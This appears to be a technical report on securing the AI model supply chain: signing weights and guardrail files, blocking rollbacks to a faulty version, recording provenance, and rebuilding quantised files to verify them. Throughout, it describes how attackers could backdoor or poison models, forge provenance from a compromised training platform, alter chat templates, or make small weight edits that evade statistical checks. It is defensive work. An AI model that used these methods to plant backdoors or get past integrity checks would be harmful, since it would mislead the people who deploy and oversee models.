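| How the publisher can notice misuse | By coming across a release it did not make | By coming across a release it did not make | By finding an unexpected entry in the log |

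A bare key suits a company that runs its own models, since it can install the public key on its own servers. Outside users must get the key another way, and if they download it from the page that offers the model, an intruder who controls the page can replace both the key and the model. The publisher can keep the private key in a hardware device, which Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* supports. This makes the key hard to copy, although an intruder with access to the device could still use it to sign.

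A certificate authority solves the delivery problem by confirming who owns a key. Norway's National Library (Nasjonalbiblioteket) signs its models this way, and its *Verify* names a Greek academic certificate authority as the body that confirmed the library's identity. The benefit depends on where the user gets the root certificate. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* have users download the certificate from NVIDIA's own model catalogue. An intruder who controlled that catalogue could supply a matching model, signature and certificate, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

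To sign a model with Sigstore, a person logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build presents the identity that its platform gives it. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, a certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The publisher therefore has no long-lived key to protect. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, and the signature bundle includes proof of the entry.

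The signature can be verified at any time after the short-lived certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. This is useful for a sound release, but it also means that the signature on a faulty release stays valid.

Anyone with a Google account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the verifier has to check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid. *Signing and Verifying Artifacts*, a handbook from the consultancy VirtusLab, distinguishes the identity a verifier accepts from the root of trust that authenticates it. The operator needs to choose both in advance. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

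An automated build can have a narrower identity than an email address, which covers everything its holder signs. The examples in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) include a GitHub identity that names the repository, the build script and the branch. If the company accepts only that identity, its servers reject a model that an employee signs from a laptop. Somebody who can change the script on that branch can still obtain a signature, so the protection depends on controlling who may edit the build rather than on guarding a key.

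A fraudulent log entry goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log for their own identity. The log also does not record where a user obtained a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two different sites carries an identical signature on both. A copy of version 2 on another site therefore still verifies after the company withdraws that version from its official page.

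### What follows from a successful check

If the cryptography is sound and the verifier used the right key or identity, successful verification proves that someone who controlled that key or identity approved the manifest, and that every listed file has the same bytes as at signing. This identifies the signer, but provenance records are needed to show who trained the model and on what data.

A signature reveals only changes made after signing, but Red Hat lists help against the poisoning of models and datasets as one of the purposes of signing. CoSAI is more careful and says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

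The signature also covers only the stored model files, not the model's answers. Sharif notes this limit of Sigstore in a draft proposal for an internet standard. A customer who chats with the hosted assistant never receives the files, so even with a perfect signature on version 3, that customer can't check which version wrote a reply and has to trust the company.

### Which models to sign, and when

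CoSAI says that producers must sign every model they derive from another, whether by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training a model to imitate another), quantisation or any other technique that alters the original. The original publisher has never seen the derived files, so the new signature shows who takes responsibility for the change. One example in NVIDIA's instructions is a repaired version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has its own signature and a name ending in "tool-calling-fix".

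A company that fine-tunes someone else's model should verify the original before training and then sign the result. CoSAI recommends including the verified information in the new model's attestations, so that later users can trace the model back to the original. Linking signatures in this way is the second of CoSAI's three maturity levels. The first is signing each model in isolation.

Laptop users in the example download only the quantised copy, which is one of the nine files. CoSAI notes that a manifest with a separate digest for each file lets a verifier check only the files it uses. But the standard command in Red Hat's test rejected a directory with one file missing, so verification would probably fail for a laptop user. The company can avoid this by signing a second manifest for the laptop download. It should produce both manifests in the same build so that the repair reaches both downloads.

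Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing during training. Sigstore's developers go further and propose that training software automatically sign every model it saves. During a repair, however, a team may build several candidate patches before one passes its tests, and automatic signing would also put a valid company signature on the ones that failed.

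The build system's early signature therefore needs a different identity from the release signature, and the production servers should accept only the release identity.

Maruseac and colleagues recommend verifying a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for deployment and before it is used as input to another model. CoSAI adds a check immediately before the files are loaded into memory, since someone could alter them on disk after the download. Sharif notes that the encrypted connection used for the download protects the data only until they arrive.

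An add-on to Kubernetes, a common system for managing server clusters, can automate the last check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes one that verifies the OMS signature before the serving program starts. It checks only workloads that carry a certain label and gives no warning if an administrator forgets the label. The cluster therefore needs a second rule that rejects unlabelled model servers.

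VirtusLab advises keeping a record of each check, including the digest, the signer, the root of trust and the result. After an incident, the company can use these records to see which machines loaded version 2 and when.

Different parties can add signatures to the same model. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, proposes that the producer, the hub, a company's security team and its quality team each attach their own statement, and that the production server require the statements from the security and quality teams. For a repaired model, the quality team's statement could be the report on the trigger tests. These statements need to stay outside the producer's manifest. Otherwise a team that removes one also has to discard the producer's signature, because the files no longer match the manifest.

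### Signing prompts, filters and classifiers

The model's manifest does not cover the system prompt in the serving software or any filter settings the company keeps in a database, so an attacker could change either without invalidating the signature.

Arif and colleagues note that their attack through wrapper scripts and configuration data fails if the defender signs the whole release, including those files, and verifies the signature when the model runs. This follows from how signatures work, but it holds only for files that someone has listed.

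OMS does not require the files to be weights. NVIDIA uses it to sign agent skills, which are directories of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task, and its guidance says that strict verification should fail if anyone adds an unsigned file later. The company could treat its guardrails in the same way and collect them in one directory:

- the system prompt
- the lists of blocked phrases and the access rules
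- the classifier, with its threshold and any reference prompts used to set it

The company could put this directory inside the model's directory and sign everything together. That is simple, but the company would then have to rehash 18 gigabytes of weights after every edit to the prompt. If prompts and filters change weekly, two separate manifests are more practical.

Separate manifests can fall out of sync, just as separately signed files can. An attacker could combine version 3's weights with last month's guardrails, and both signatures would verify. The pairing matters because a probe threshold that works with one set of weights can give wrong results with another, as Shire and Kim found.

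A third signed file, the release record, can specify which model manifest and guardrail manifest belong together. It is a short text file containing the root digest of each. The server verifies the record, checks that both manifests match it, and only then loads anything. A change to the system prompt requires a new guardrail manifest and a new record, but the model's signature does not change.

The serving software also has to read the prompt from the verified directory. If it still takes the prompt from a database, the company has signed a file that the software doesn't use. The company cannot sign in advance the text that is only produced or retrieved during a conversation, such as the customer's question and the orders that the assistant looks up. It can sign the template that arranges this text and the rule that limits the lookup to one customer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification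 for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that some deployments combine models, adapters and prompt templates in real time. For those, the record has to list every permitted combination, or at least every permitted part.

A guardrail is harder to sign when an outside provider runs it. If the assistant sends each message to an external moderation service, the company has no file to hash. It can sign the settings it sends, including a version name if the service offers one, but it has to trust the provider not to change the classifier behind that name.

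Emergency filters have to go live within minutes, and a slow signing procedure will tempt staff to bypass it. The company can give the on-call team its own signing identity and configure the servers to accept it for guardrail manifests only. The team also needs authority to sign a release record that changes the guardrails but not the weights. Someone who stole this identity could weaken the filters but not replace the model.

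### Keeping the faulty version out

If an administrator restores a server from last month's backup, or an attacker offers version 2 from another site, the signature is still genuine, the identity is still the company's, and all nine digests still match. Sigstore's documented verification command takes the model, the signature, the expected identity and the login provider, but has no argument for the version, so it accepts version 2 as well as version 3.

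A version floor is the most direct remedy. The company adds a release number to the signed record, and each server stores the lowest number it may run. After the repair, the company raises the floor to 3. Relabeling version 2 as version 3 would invalidate the record's signature. An attacker with full control of the server can still lower the stored floor, and a server rebuilt from an old backup may start with the old floor unless it fetches the current one before loading a model.

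A floor also blocks deliberate rollbacks. If version 3 turns out to be worse and the company wants to return to version 1, a server with a floor of 3 will reject version 1. The company has to issue and sign a new release record, numbered 4, that points to version 1's files. The files and their original signature stay the same.

If the record has an expiry date, the company does not have to reach every server to withdraw a release. Suppose each record is valid for 14 days and the company renews it every 7. If the company finds a fault and stops renewing, the faulty release can run for another 7 to 14 days. Shorter periods reduce this exposure but increase the risk of an outage, because a failure in the signing system would eventually stop healthy servers too. Expiry also works poorly on laptops, which may be offline for weeks or have their clocks set wrong.

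A digest denylist blocks particular files immediately. Version 3 reuses three of version 2's four shards, so listing all of version 2's digests would also block the repaired model. The right entries are the digests of the old third shard and the old quantised copy, and the root digest of version 2's manifest. If the company had made the repair in the system prompt, the two versions would share every model file, and only the guardrail manifest and the release record would distinguish them.

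An attacker can evade a denylist by changing a single byte of the file, which changes its digest. But the altered file fails the signature check, so each control catches what the other misses. Neither catches models that other people have derived from version 2, because a fine-tuned model has its own digests and its own valid signature. Only an accurate record of its origin would connect it with the fault.

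Servers also have to receive the latest denylist or floor. An attacker who controls the network can keep sending last month's list, which has a valid signature too. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates, addresses this problem. The publisher maintains four kinds of signed file, each with a version number and an expiry date:

- The root file lists the keys for every role and the number of signatures that each role needs.
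- The targets file lists what users may install, with digests.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of each targets file.
- The timestamp file points to the current snapshot and expires soonest, for example after a day.

When the company releases version 3, it removes version 2 from the targets file and raises that file's number from 11 to 12. It then issues a new snapshot, number 41, and a new timestamp, number 119. A server that receives these files stores their numbers to protect against rollback attacks. If an attacker later offers the old files with timestamp 118, the server rejects them because 118 is lower than the stored number.

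A server that has not yet received notice of version 3 has no higher number to compare against, so the attacker can keep sending it timestamp 118, whose contents are all consistent. The expiry date defeats this attack, called a freeze attack, because timestamp 118 expires after a day and the server can then detect that it is missing current information. TUF controls only what a server fetches, so the company has to decide whether a server in this position should stop answering customers or continue with version 2 and raise an alarm.

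The numbers protect the lists, not the individual models. If the company forgets to remove version 2 from the targets file, the newest list will still include it and TUF will deliver it. TUF also has no effect on anyone who downloads version 2 elsewhere and runs only the OMS check. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its root keys, which protects those keys against replay but does not retire models signed using Sigstore.

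TUF can work alongside OMS without duplicating it. The company lists the small release record as the TUF target. The digests in that record identify the manifests, which in turn identify the weights.

### If the signing key or identity was compromised

A floor or an expiry date works only if the attacker cannot sign a new record. Someone with a stolen bare key can give version 2 a higher number and a later date. The thief can also backdate a bare signature, because it contains no independent proof of when it was made. The company has to replace the public key on every verifier, which makes its sound releases fail verification too. It then has to check those releases against digests stored out of the thief's reach and sign them again.

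A certificate authority can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but this only affects verifiers that check for revocations. To keep accepting older releases, those verifiers also need trusted timestamps that show which signatures predate the theft.

With Sigstore, the thief takes over an account or a build. Changing the password stops new signatures, but existing ones still pass verification. The log helps because a verifier rejects any signature without a log entry, so the company can get a complete list of the usable signatures under its identity. It can compare that list with its own releases and put the fraudulent signatures on the denylist. If it does not trust the comparison, it can move to a new identity, sign the good releases again and have its servers reject the old identity.

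TUF limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing authority among several keys. A thief with only the timestamp key can hold servers at the current release but cannot add a model to the list. The targets key alone is not enough either, because servers also require a matching snapshot and timestamp. The root keys can stay offline with several people, who replace a stolen key by publishing a new root file. Servers accept that file only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed it.

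A thief might also sign a record numbered 999,999, so that every later genuine release looks like a rollback. Under TUF, when the publisher replaces the snapshot or timestamp key, servers discard the version numbers they remember for the snapshot and timestamp files. A company that builds its own version floor needs a similar reset, which should require stronger authorisation than an ordinary release.

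New signing keys don't help if the attacker controls the build system, as the SolarWinds intruders did. The company has to clean or replace that system first, because anything built on it could contain the attacker's changes and still have a valid new signature.

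## What a provenance record proves

A provenance record for version 3 lists the model that the repair started from, the data and code it used, and the platform that ran the job. A company that keeps such records can search them to find every model derived from a poisoned dataset or a faulty checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). But an attacker who controls the training platform can use it to sign a false record.

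### The parts of a statement

An in-toto statement has three parts. The subject lists the files the statement is about, each with its digest. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as provenance or a test result, so that software can parse the rest. The predicate is the claim itself. The signature covers all three parts.

A bare signature on a file means whatever the signer and verifier agreed beforehand, and according to SLSA, each further meaning needs a new set of keys. If the company's quality team signs statements instead, it can use the same key for a test result and a licence check without anyone mistaking one for the other.

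### The record for one repair

Suppose the new third shard came from a short fine-tune of version 2 that trained only the layers stored in that shard. In SLSA's format for provenance, the record would have this content (the digests are again invented and shortened):

| Part of the record | Content for this repair |
|---|---|
| Subject | Third shard of version 3, digest 91b4… |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
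| Build type | The company's template for fine-tuning jobs |
| External parameters, chosen by whoever starts the job | Code repository, release branch, name of the settings file |
| Resolved dependencies, the inputs with their digests | Parent model: version 2, root digest c803…; repair data: 6be2…; training code: revision 4d9e…; training framework: a15c… |
| Builder | Identity of the company's training platform |
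| Run metadata | Job number, start and finish times |

The settings, such as the learning rate, number of steps and random seed, are in a file next to the training code. SLSA recommends this because the digest of the code revision then covers the settings, so a verifier who accepts the revision doesn't have to check each value.

The rebuilt quantised copy needs its own record because a different program made it. That record's subject is the quantised file, 3fd8…, and its dependencies are the four shards, the tokenizer, the chat template and the conversion program.

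A verifier first checks the signature, the builder and the file's digest. It then compares the repository, build type and parameters with the values it expects, and should reject any parameter it does not recognise. Checking the dependencies afterwards is optional.

An urgent fix can easily fail the comparison, because engineers may build it from a side branch or with a special option. The company then has to move the fix to the release branch or change the expected values. SLSA suggests that two people approve any change to the expected values, since an attacker who can edit them can make a malicious build pass.

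### What the build levels guarantee

Version 1.2 of the specification, which SLSA (2025) released in November, grades the record by how hard it is to forge.

| Build level | What the level requires | Difficulty of forging the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There is no record |
| 1 | A record, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
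| 3 | A platform that also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Takes an exploit beyond most attackers |

Isolation matters for training because jobs often reuse a copy of the dataset that an earlier job tokenized and stored. If an attacker could alter that copy, the model would train on poisoned text while the record listed the clean dataset. Level 3 rules this out by requiring the same output whether or not the job uses the stored copy. If someone logs into a running job and changes it, Level 3 also requires the platform to list the intervention among the external parameters, so the record no longer matches the expected values.

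Even at Level 3, the list of dependencies only has to be a "best effort". In the repair's record, the parent model and the training data are both dependencies. A platform can therefore meet Level 3 and still omit a dataset that the training script downloaded halfway through the run. The dependencies it does list are reliable at this level.

Level 3 also allows a job to call a computing service outside the platform's trust boundary. If a hosted platform trains a model on a separate GPU cluster and collects the weights, the record can qualify for Level 3 even though the training ran on unhardened machines. Anyone who relies on a Level 3 record for a model should ask whether the GPUs are inside the trust boundary and whether the platform blocks undeclared downloads.

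An early draft of the specification had a fourth level with a complete list of dependencies, which may or may not return. Version 1.2 instead added a track for source code, which grades how a revision was made. That covers the training script but hardly a dataset collected from the web, since SLSA defines a source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly. According to SLSA's *What's new*, a page of the working draft, two more tracks are in development, one for checking the components of the build platform and one for controlling risk from third-party dependencies. Both are relevant to the gaps above. In January 2026 the draft still listed 1.2 as the current version.

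### Finding every descendant of a bad file

Records form a chain because the output digest of one job reappears among the inputs of the next. Suppose investigators trace the leak to a set of chat logs that the company used to train version 2. The company and its partners have records of six jobs:

| Job | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Version 1, the chat logs | Version 2 |
| B | Version 2 | Quantised copy of version 2 |
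| C | Version 2, repair data | Version 3 |
| D | Version 3 | Quantised copy of version 3 |
| E | Version 2, French dialogues | A partner's French assistant |
| F | Version 1, product manuals | A search assistant |

The search begins with the digest of the chat logs, which appears only in job A, so version 2 is affected. Version 2 is an input to jobs B, C and E, which adds three more models. One of these, version 3, is an input to job D, which adds a fifth. No job uses the remaining outputs, so the search ends with five affected models. The search assistant descends from version 1 and is not among them.

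Version 3 is on the list even though it was meant as the fix, because its training started from the faulty version 2. The list shows which models to test, and some of them may turn out to be sound. If the company had retrained from version 1 without the chat logs, the new model would have no link to the logs.

Each record points back to its inputs, so the records of a single model lead only to its ancestors. To find descendants, the company needs the records of every model that might be one. It will find the French assistant only if the partner shares or publishes its records. SLSA recommends putting a hash of each record and a pointer to the record in a transparency log, which would make published records easier to find. CoSAI expects some suppliers to provide no detailed lineage. During an incident, it is safer to treat a model without records as a possible descendant.

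The links also break easily. If the record for job A lists the root digest of version 2 and the record for job E lists the digests of version 2's four shards, a simple search for matching digests won't connect the two jobs. If somebody removes duplicates from the chat logs, the cleaned file has a new digest, and only a record of the cleaning step links it to the original.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes recording training data down to the single document. The publisher builds a Merkle tree by hashing every document, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until one root digest remains. To prove that a collection of 15 million documents includes a particular one, the publisher supplies about 24 digests, less than a kilobyte in total, from which anyone can recompute the root. Investigators who have found a poisoned document could use this to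 learn which collections contain it, provided the copies are identical to the byte. The same kind of proof cannot show that a document is absent. To confirm that a company retrained without their data, a customer would need someone to check the full list of document digests.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that publishers also record each checkpoint in a training run, listing the previous checkpoint and the training data. Two releases trained from the same faulty checkpoint can then be traced to it. The publisher could also find the last checkpoint before the poisoned data was added and retrain from there, which would take less compute than starting over.

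### Signed test and scan results

A signed test or scan result is only useful if the statement also contains the details that give it a definite meaning.

| Detail | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Digest of everything tested, including prompt and classifier for a behaviour test | The result might belong to version 2 or to a patch that the company rejected |
| Name and version of the tool, with its detection rules | If the tool proves to have a bug, nobody knows which results to repeat |
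| Date | Nobody can tell whether the scan came before or after the discovery of a new attack |
| Test set and pass mark | "Passed" could mean 300 clean attempts or three |

SLSA's verification summary is a ready-made form for reporting results. It gives the verifier's identity, the policy it applied, and whether the files passed. The form was designed to report build levels, but SLSA also allows it to report properties outside its tracks. The date and tool version are optional, so a company that uses the form for scans should require both.

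A summary can leave out the underlying evidence. SLSA mentions a publisher that does not want to reveal that a release contains an embargoed patch. The company in the example could likewise attest that version 3 passed its tests without publishing the trigger phrase, which attackers could use on every laptop still running version 2.

Failed results are easy to suppress. An attacker who controls a download page can delete the statement that a model failed a scan, and a publisher can repeat a test until the model passes and sign only the last run. Servers should therefore require a recent pass and never accept a model just because no failed result was found. The test service can expose repeated runs by logging each run when it starts.

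### Formats designed for models

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, developed its format to show where photographs and videos come from. A file's record lists the "ingredients" it was made from, and C2PA's guidance applies this to models. A fine-tuned model or an adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The basic format therefore works well for recording what a repaired model was made from, but the guidance leaves training settings and the security of the training environment to future versions. One of its examples also specifies SHA-1, an old hash function, for a file of model weights. Researchers can produce two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a publisher who copies the example should use SHA-256 instead.

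CycloneDX is a format for a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. It has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. If a version of a library turns out to be faulty, a company can search its inventories for every model whose training used that version. According to SLSA, a bill of materials usually describes components in more detail than provenance, which the platform itself generates. Sharif objects that CycloneDX documents a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. This is true of an unsigned inventory, but a publisher can sign the file, as C2PA proposes for SPDX, a similar format.

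Sharif's own draft links five records: training data, weights, quantised copy, deployment and individual answers. Each contains the hash of the record before it. The record for a quantised copy identifies the source model and gives the rounding error for each layer, since an unusually large error might indicate tampering. The record for full-precision weights refers to training data but has no field for a parent model. This is a serious gap for repairs, because the format cannot link version 3 to version 2 without an extension.

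The draft would have the server sign every answer together with the digest of the weights, so that a customer who only chats with the assistant could see which version replied. But the provider's own software inserts that digest, so the customer still has to trust the provider or check the evidence from the server's hardware, which the draft also provides for.

| Format | How it links a repair to its parent | Main weakness for repairs | Status |
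|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Lists the parent as a dependency | The list may be incomplete | Version 1.2, November 2025 |
| C2PA guidance | Lists the parent as an ingredient | Training settings left for later | Guidance for version 2.2 of the standard |
| CycloneDX | Describes the lineage | Needs a signature to be reliable | Published format |
| Sharif's draft | Only for quantised copies | No parent field for full weights | Individual draft of March 2026, due to expire on 2 October 2026 |

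The draft is an individual submission, so it has no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that hosts it, and no second version had appeared by September. A company that needs records now can use SLSA's provenance format and add an inventory for the details the format lacks. Support in signing tools is less complete. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OMS library.

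### When the builder signs a false record

Suppose an attacker controls the company's training platform. The attacker adds backdoored examples to the repair data, lets the job run, and makes the platform write the digest of the clean dataset, 6be2…, into the record. The record still passes every check, because the output digest matches the file, the signature is genuine, the verifiers trust the builder, and the parameters have the expected values.

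Level 3 does not prevent this. It protects the record from people who can start jobs, but SLSA explicitly does not cover a compromise of the platform itself, such as one by a malicious insider. Two-person approval and audit logs make such a compromise less likely, and consumers are supposed to assess a platform before they trust it. If the company runs its own platform and there is no independent audit, outsiders can rely only on the company's claims.

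CoSAI accepts that some claims will be false and leaves consumers to stop trusting whoever signed them. That limits later damage, but the company still has to find the models the platform built while the attacker controlled it. The company can make a first list from the builder identity and job times in the records. A compromised platform can also falsify the times, so the company should compare them with the entry times in the transparency log.

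A second platform could repeat the job and sign its own record. If both platforms report the same output digest from the same inputs, an attacker would have had to compromise both. This comparison works only if training produces identical bytes each time, which is the subject of the next section. SLSA lists other limits. Two platforms that run the same software can be compromised by the same attack, and both will reproduce a model from poisoned data. A company with private code and data must either open them to outside platforms or pay for several platforms of its own.

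It takes less work to have different parties attest to different parts of the job. The data team signs the digest of the dataset it approved, and the storage service signs a list of the files that the job read. If that list includes a file missing from the platform's record, somebody should investigate. This catches an attacker who loads extra data from the company's storage, but not one who changes the examples in the platform's memory after the job has read them.

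### Records signed inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is meant to protect a job even from the operator of the machine. The processor isolates the job's memory and measures the software that it starts, which means that it hashes it. It can then sign those measurements for an outsider to check. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use Intel TDX, a feature of Intel's processors that protects a whole virtual machine, to produce provenance for models. One job runs as follows:

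1. A monitoring program hashes every input and checks it against the known good values in a transparency log.
2. The training runs inside the protected virtual machine, and the processor measures the firmware and software.
3. When the job ends, the program signs a record of the inputs, outputs and measurements with a key generated inside the protected environment.
4. The record includes the hash of each verified input's own record, which links the new model to its parent and data.
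5. The program sends the record to the log, an append-only Merkle tree. Each pipeline can have its own tree, with the root of the previous pipeline's tree embedded in it, so that a verifier can follow the chain without searching one enormous tree.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a small language model from 2018. Training took less than 8% longer in all cases, mainly because the prototype had to generate the records. At that rate, a ten-hour repair would take up to 48 minutes longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

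They call these tests preliminary and give no absolute times. All three work at Intel, which makes the hardware. Earlier work they cite measured an overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2 in Intel's protected environments, so the figure is plausible. The figure is still uncertain for the example, because BERT has at most 340 million parameters and the assistant has 7 billion.

A model of that size also trains on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues protect data as it moves between the processor and GPU, but they describe attestation of the GPUs themselves as an open problem. Without that attestation, the signed measurements do not cover the chips that compute most of the new weights.

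Their threat model includes a dishonest cloud provider but excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. This exclusion matters because a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. Trusted hardware therefore protects better against an attacker who has broken into the platform over the network than against the platform's owner.

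The measurements also show only which software ran. If the company's training script adds the backdoor, the hardware will still produce a valid attestation for that script. Somebody has to read the script and examine the data before accepting the digests as known good values.

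## Rebuilding and re-checking a model: experiments on repeatability and cost

If somebody else can rebuild a program from its source and get the same bytes, users no longer have to trust the original builder. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, tests this by building its packages twice under deliberately different conditions. Liu and Tsai report that about 96.9% of the packages in one release were identical in both builds.

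An outsider can check some quantised models in the same way, although publishers rarely disclose enough to make this easy. Repeating a whole training run is also possible, but so far it has taken several times as much computing as ordinary training.

### Why the same weights can give different quantised files

Liu and Tsai treat quantisation as a transformation with five inputs:

- the full-precision weights
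- the recipe, meaning the number format for each tensor (one of the arrays that hold the weights)
- the calibration input, a file of statistics on which weights matter most, which a program collects by running the model on sample text
- the parts that are not weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template
- the environment, meaning the version of the quantisation program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor

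Liu and Tsai found that rebuilt quantised files differed in the weights themselves. In ordinary software, differences between builds often come from a timestamp or a folder name, which developers can strip out. If the environment affects the weights, two honest people can start from the same model and produce different files, so a mismatch no longer proves tampering.

The cause is a rounding effect called floating-point contraction, which an open-source developer had already reported and Liu and Tsai confirmed independently. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number, and a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale. Multiplying the whole number by the scale gives the approximate weight. The program searches for the scale that causes the least error, and this search repeatedly calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors can do the multiplication and addition in one instruction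 and round once, instead of rounding after each operation. The compiler decides which method the program uses.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.24 × 1.13 − 1.40. The exact product is 1.4012. If the computer rounds it to 1.40 before subtracting, the result is 0, but if it rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0012. A difference this small can decide between two candidate scales that are almost equally good. A weight of 0.352 is stored in the file as 4 with a scale of 0.100 (0.352 ÷ 0.100 = 3.52) but as 3 with a scale of 0.101 (3.49).

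Liu and Tsai used llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format, to quantise the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an ARM Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. Each machine produced identical bytes in ten repeats, but the two machines' files differed in three of the four formats tested. All four matched when contraction, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, was switched off. In the one format they checked for quality, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it, a difference within the margin of error. llama.cpp does not switch contraction off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

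### What publishers disclose and what a rebuild needs

The August 2026 census of 198 popular GGUF repositories from 61 publishers found no complete record of a build environment. An outsider could in principle obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration file for 148 of the repositories. The true number may be lower, because the census accepted the weights of the declared base model even if the publisher had quantised a fine-tuned version. Only 111 repositories contained a full-precision GGUF file themselves. Publishers named the llama.cpp release they had used on 19 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models). No card gave the compiler, processor type or contraction setting for the build, and the GGUF format has no field for them.

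Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each model. All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most publishers do.

| Information and settings for the rebuild | 4-bit files that matched | 8-bit files that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, published weights and calibration file | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
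| The same plus the exact recipe, on ARM with contraction | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same plus the exact recipe, on ARM without contraction | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same plus the exact recipe, on x86 without contraction | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The recipe was missing because the model cards named only a standard preset, while the publisher had kept some tensors of three models at higher precision. A verifier can read each tensor's actual format from the header of the published file, but has to guess the contraction setting because it does not appear anywhere.

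The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. The two 8-bit files that failed only on ARM differed in blocks where every weight is zero. The two processor types store different codes for such a block, but both codes mean zero. An exact comparison can therefore reject a file that would behave identically.

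The trial shows that little information is missing and that publishers could easily supply it. Liu and Tsai establish that an outsider could rebuild at least three of the 198 files by trying likely settings, but not how many in total.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. A copy recomputed from the same weights, the same sample text and the stated release had 186 entries, none of which exactly matched the published values. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantising with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check the result therefore has to distribute the exact calibration file and record its digest, not just describe how to make it.

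### What an exact match leaves unchecked

A matching rebuild shows that nobody tampered with the quantisation step, but the source weights could still be malicious. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Egashira and colleagues, who prepared full-precision models that misbehaved only after quantisation. An independent rebuild of such a model would match and contain the same attack. When Liu and Tsai first tried that paper's code on a small model, the attack did not work, so the method may take some skill. A publisher should still test the quantised copy separately, because testing the full-precision model would miss this kind of attack.

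Liu and Tsai also compared only the tensors in their trial, excluding the file's metadata because the quantisation program writes local file paths there, which differ between computers. A GGUF file's metadata includes the chat template, so comparing only the tensors will not reveal the template attack that Fogel and colleagues demonstrated. The verifier needs to compare the template separately with the publisher's signed version.

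It is not safe to accept a rebuild that almost matches, because deliberate edits can be as small as the differences caused by a change of environment. Changing the environment without tampering altered only about 0.2% of the weights in one 4-bit model, mostly by tiny amounts, while random tampering tends to make larger changes. But a verifier who does not know the original environment has to tolerate a range of differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits could go undetected within that range in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also made a few deliberate edits to the weights for a single word, small enough that none of their statistical tests detected them. The edited model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts.

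Checking a random sample of an exactly reproducible file can save most of the work, but the saving shrinks as the attacker alters fewer blocks. If *m* of *N* blocks are altered and the verifier rebuilds *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least

1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*)

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. For a 95% chance of detecting tampering, a verifier has to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, if an attacker has altered 100 blocks, and 95% of the file if the attacker has altered only one.

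### The quantised copies of a repaired model

The company signed its own quantised copy of version 3, but other people may have made copies of version 2 in other formats. Each of those copies keeps the fault until its publisher replaces it with one quantised from version 3, and the company's signature does not cover the replacement either.

The company can let others check its copy by publishing the calibration file and adding the file's digest, the exact recipe, the compiler settings and the processor type to the copy's provenance record. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model sign a full list of the inputs, and that independent rebuilders publish their results in a transparency log. Laptop users could then rely on the results of several rebuilders instead of rebuilding the model themselves.

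A calibration file made from version 2 contains statistics from the faulty model. The company can reuse it or make a new one from version 3, but it has to record which it chose. Reusing the old file makes checking easier, because tensors that the patch did not touch should come out of the same quantisation program unchanged, and any difference in them would deserve investigation.

### Repeating a training run

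Ordinary training software often has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why another type of machine can still give a different result. Training adds up long lists of numbers, and the order affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among thousands of parallel units, and different processors split it differently. Each small difference changes the weights, which changes every later step.

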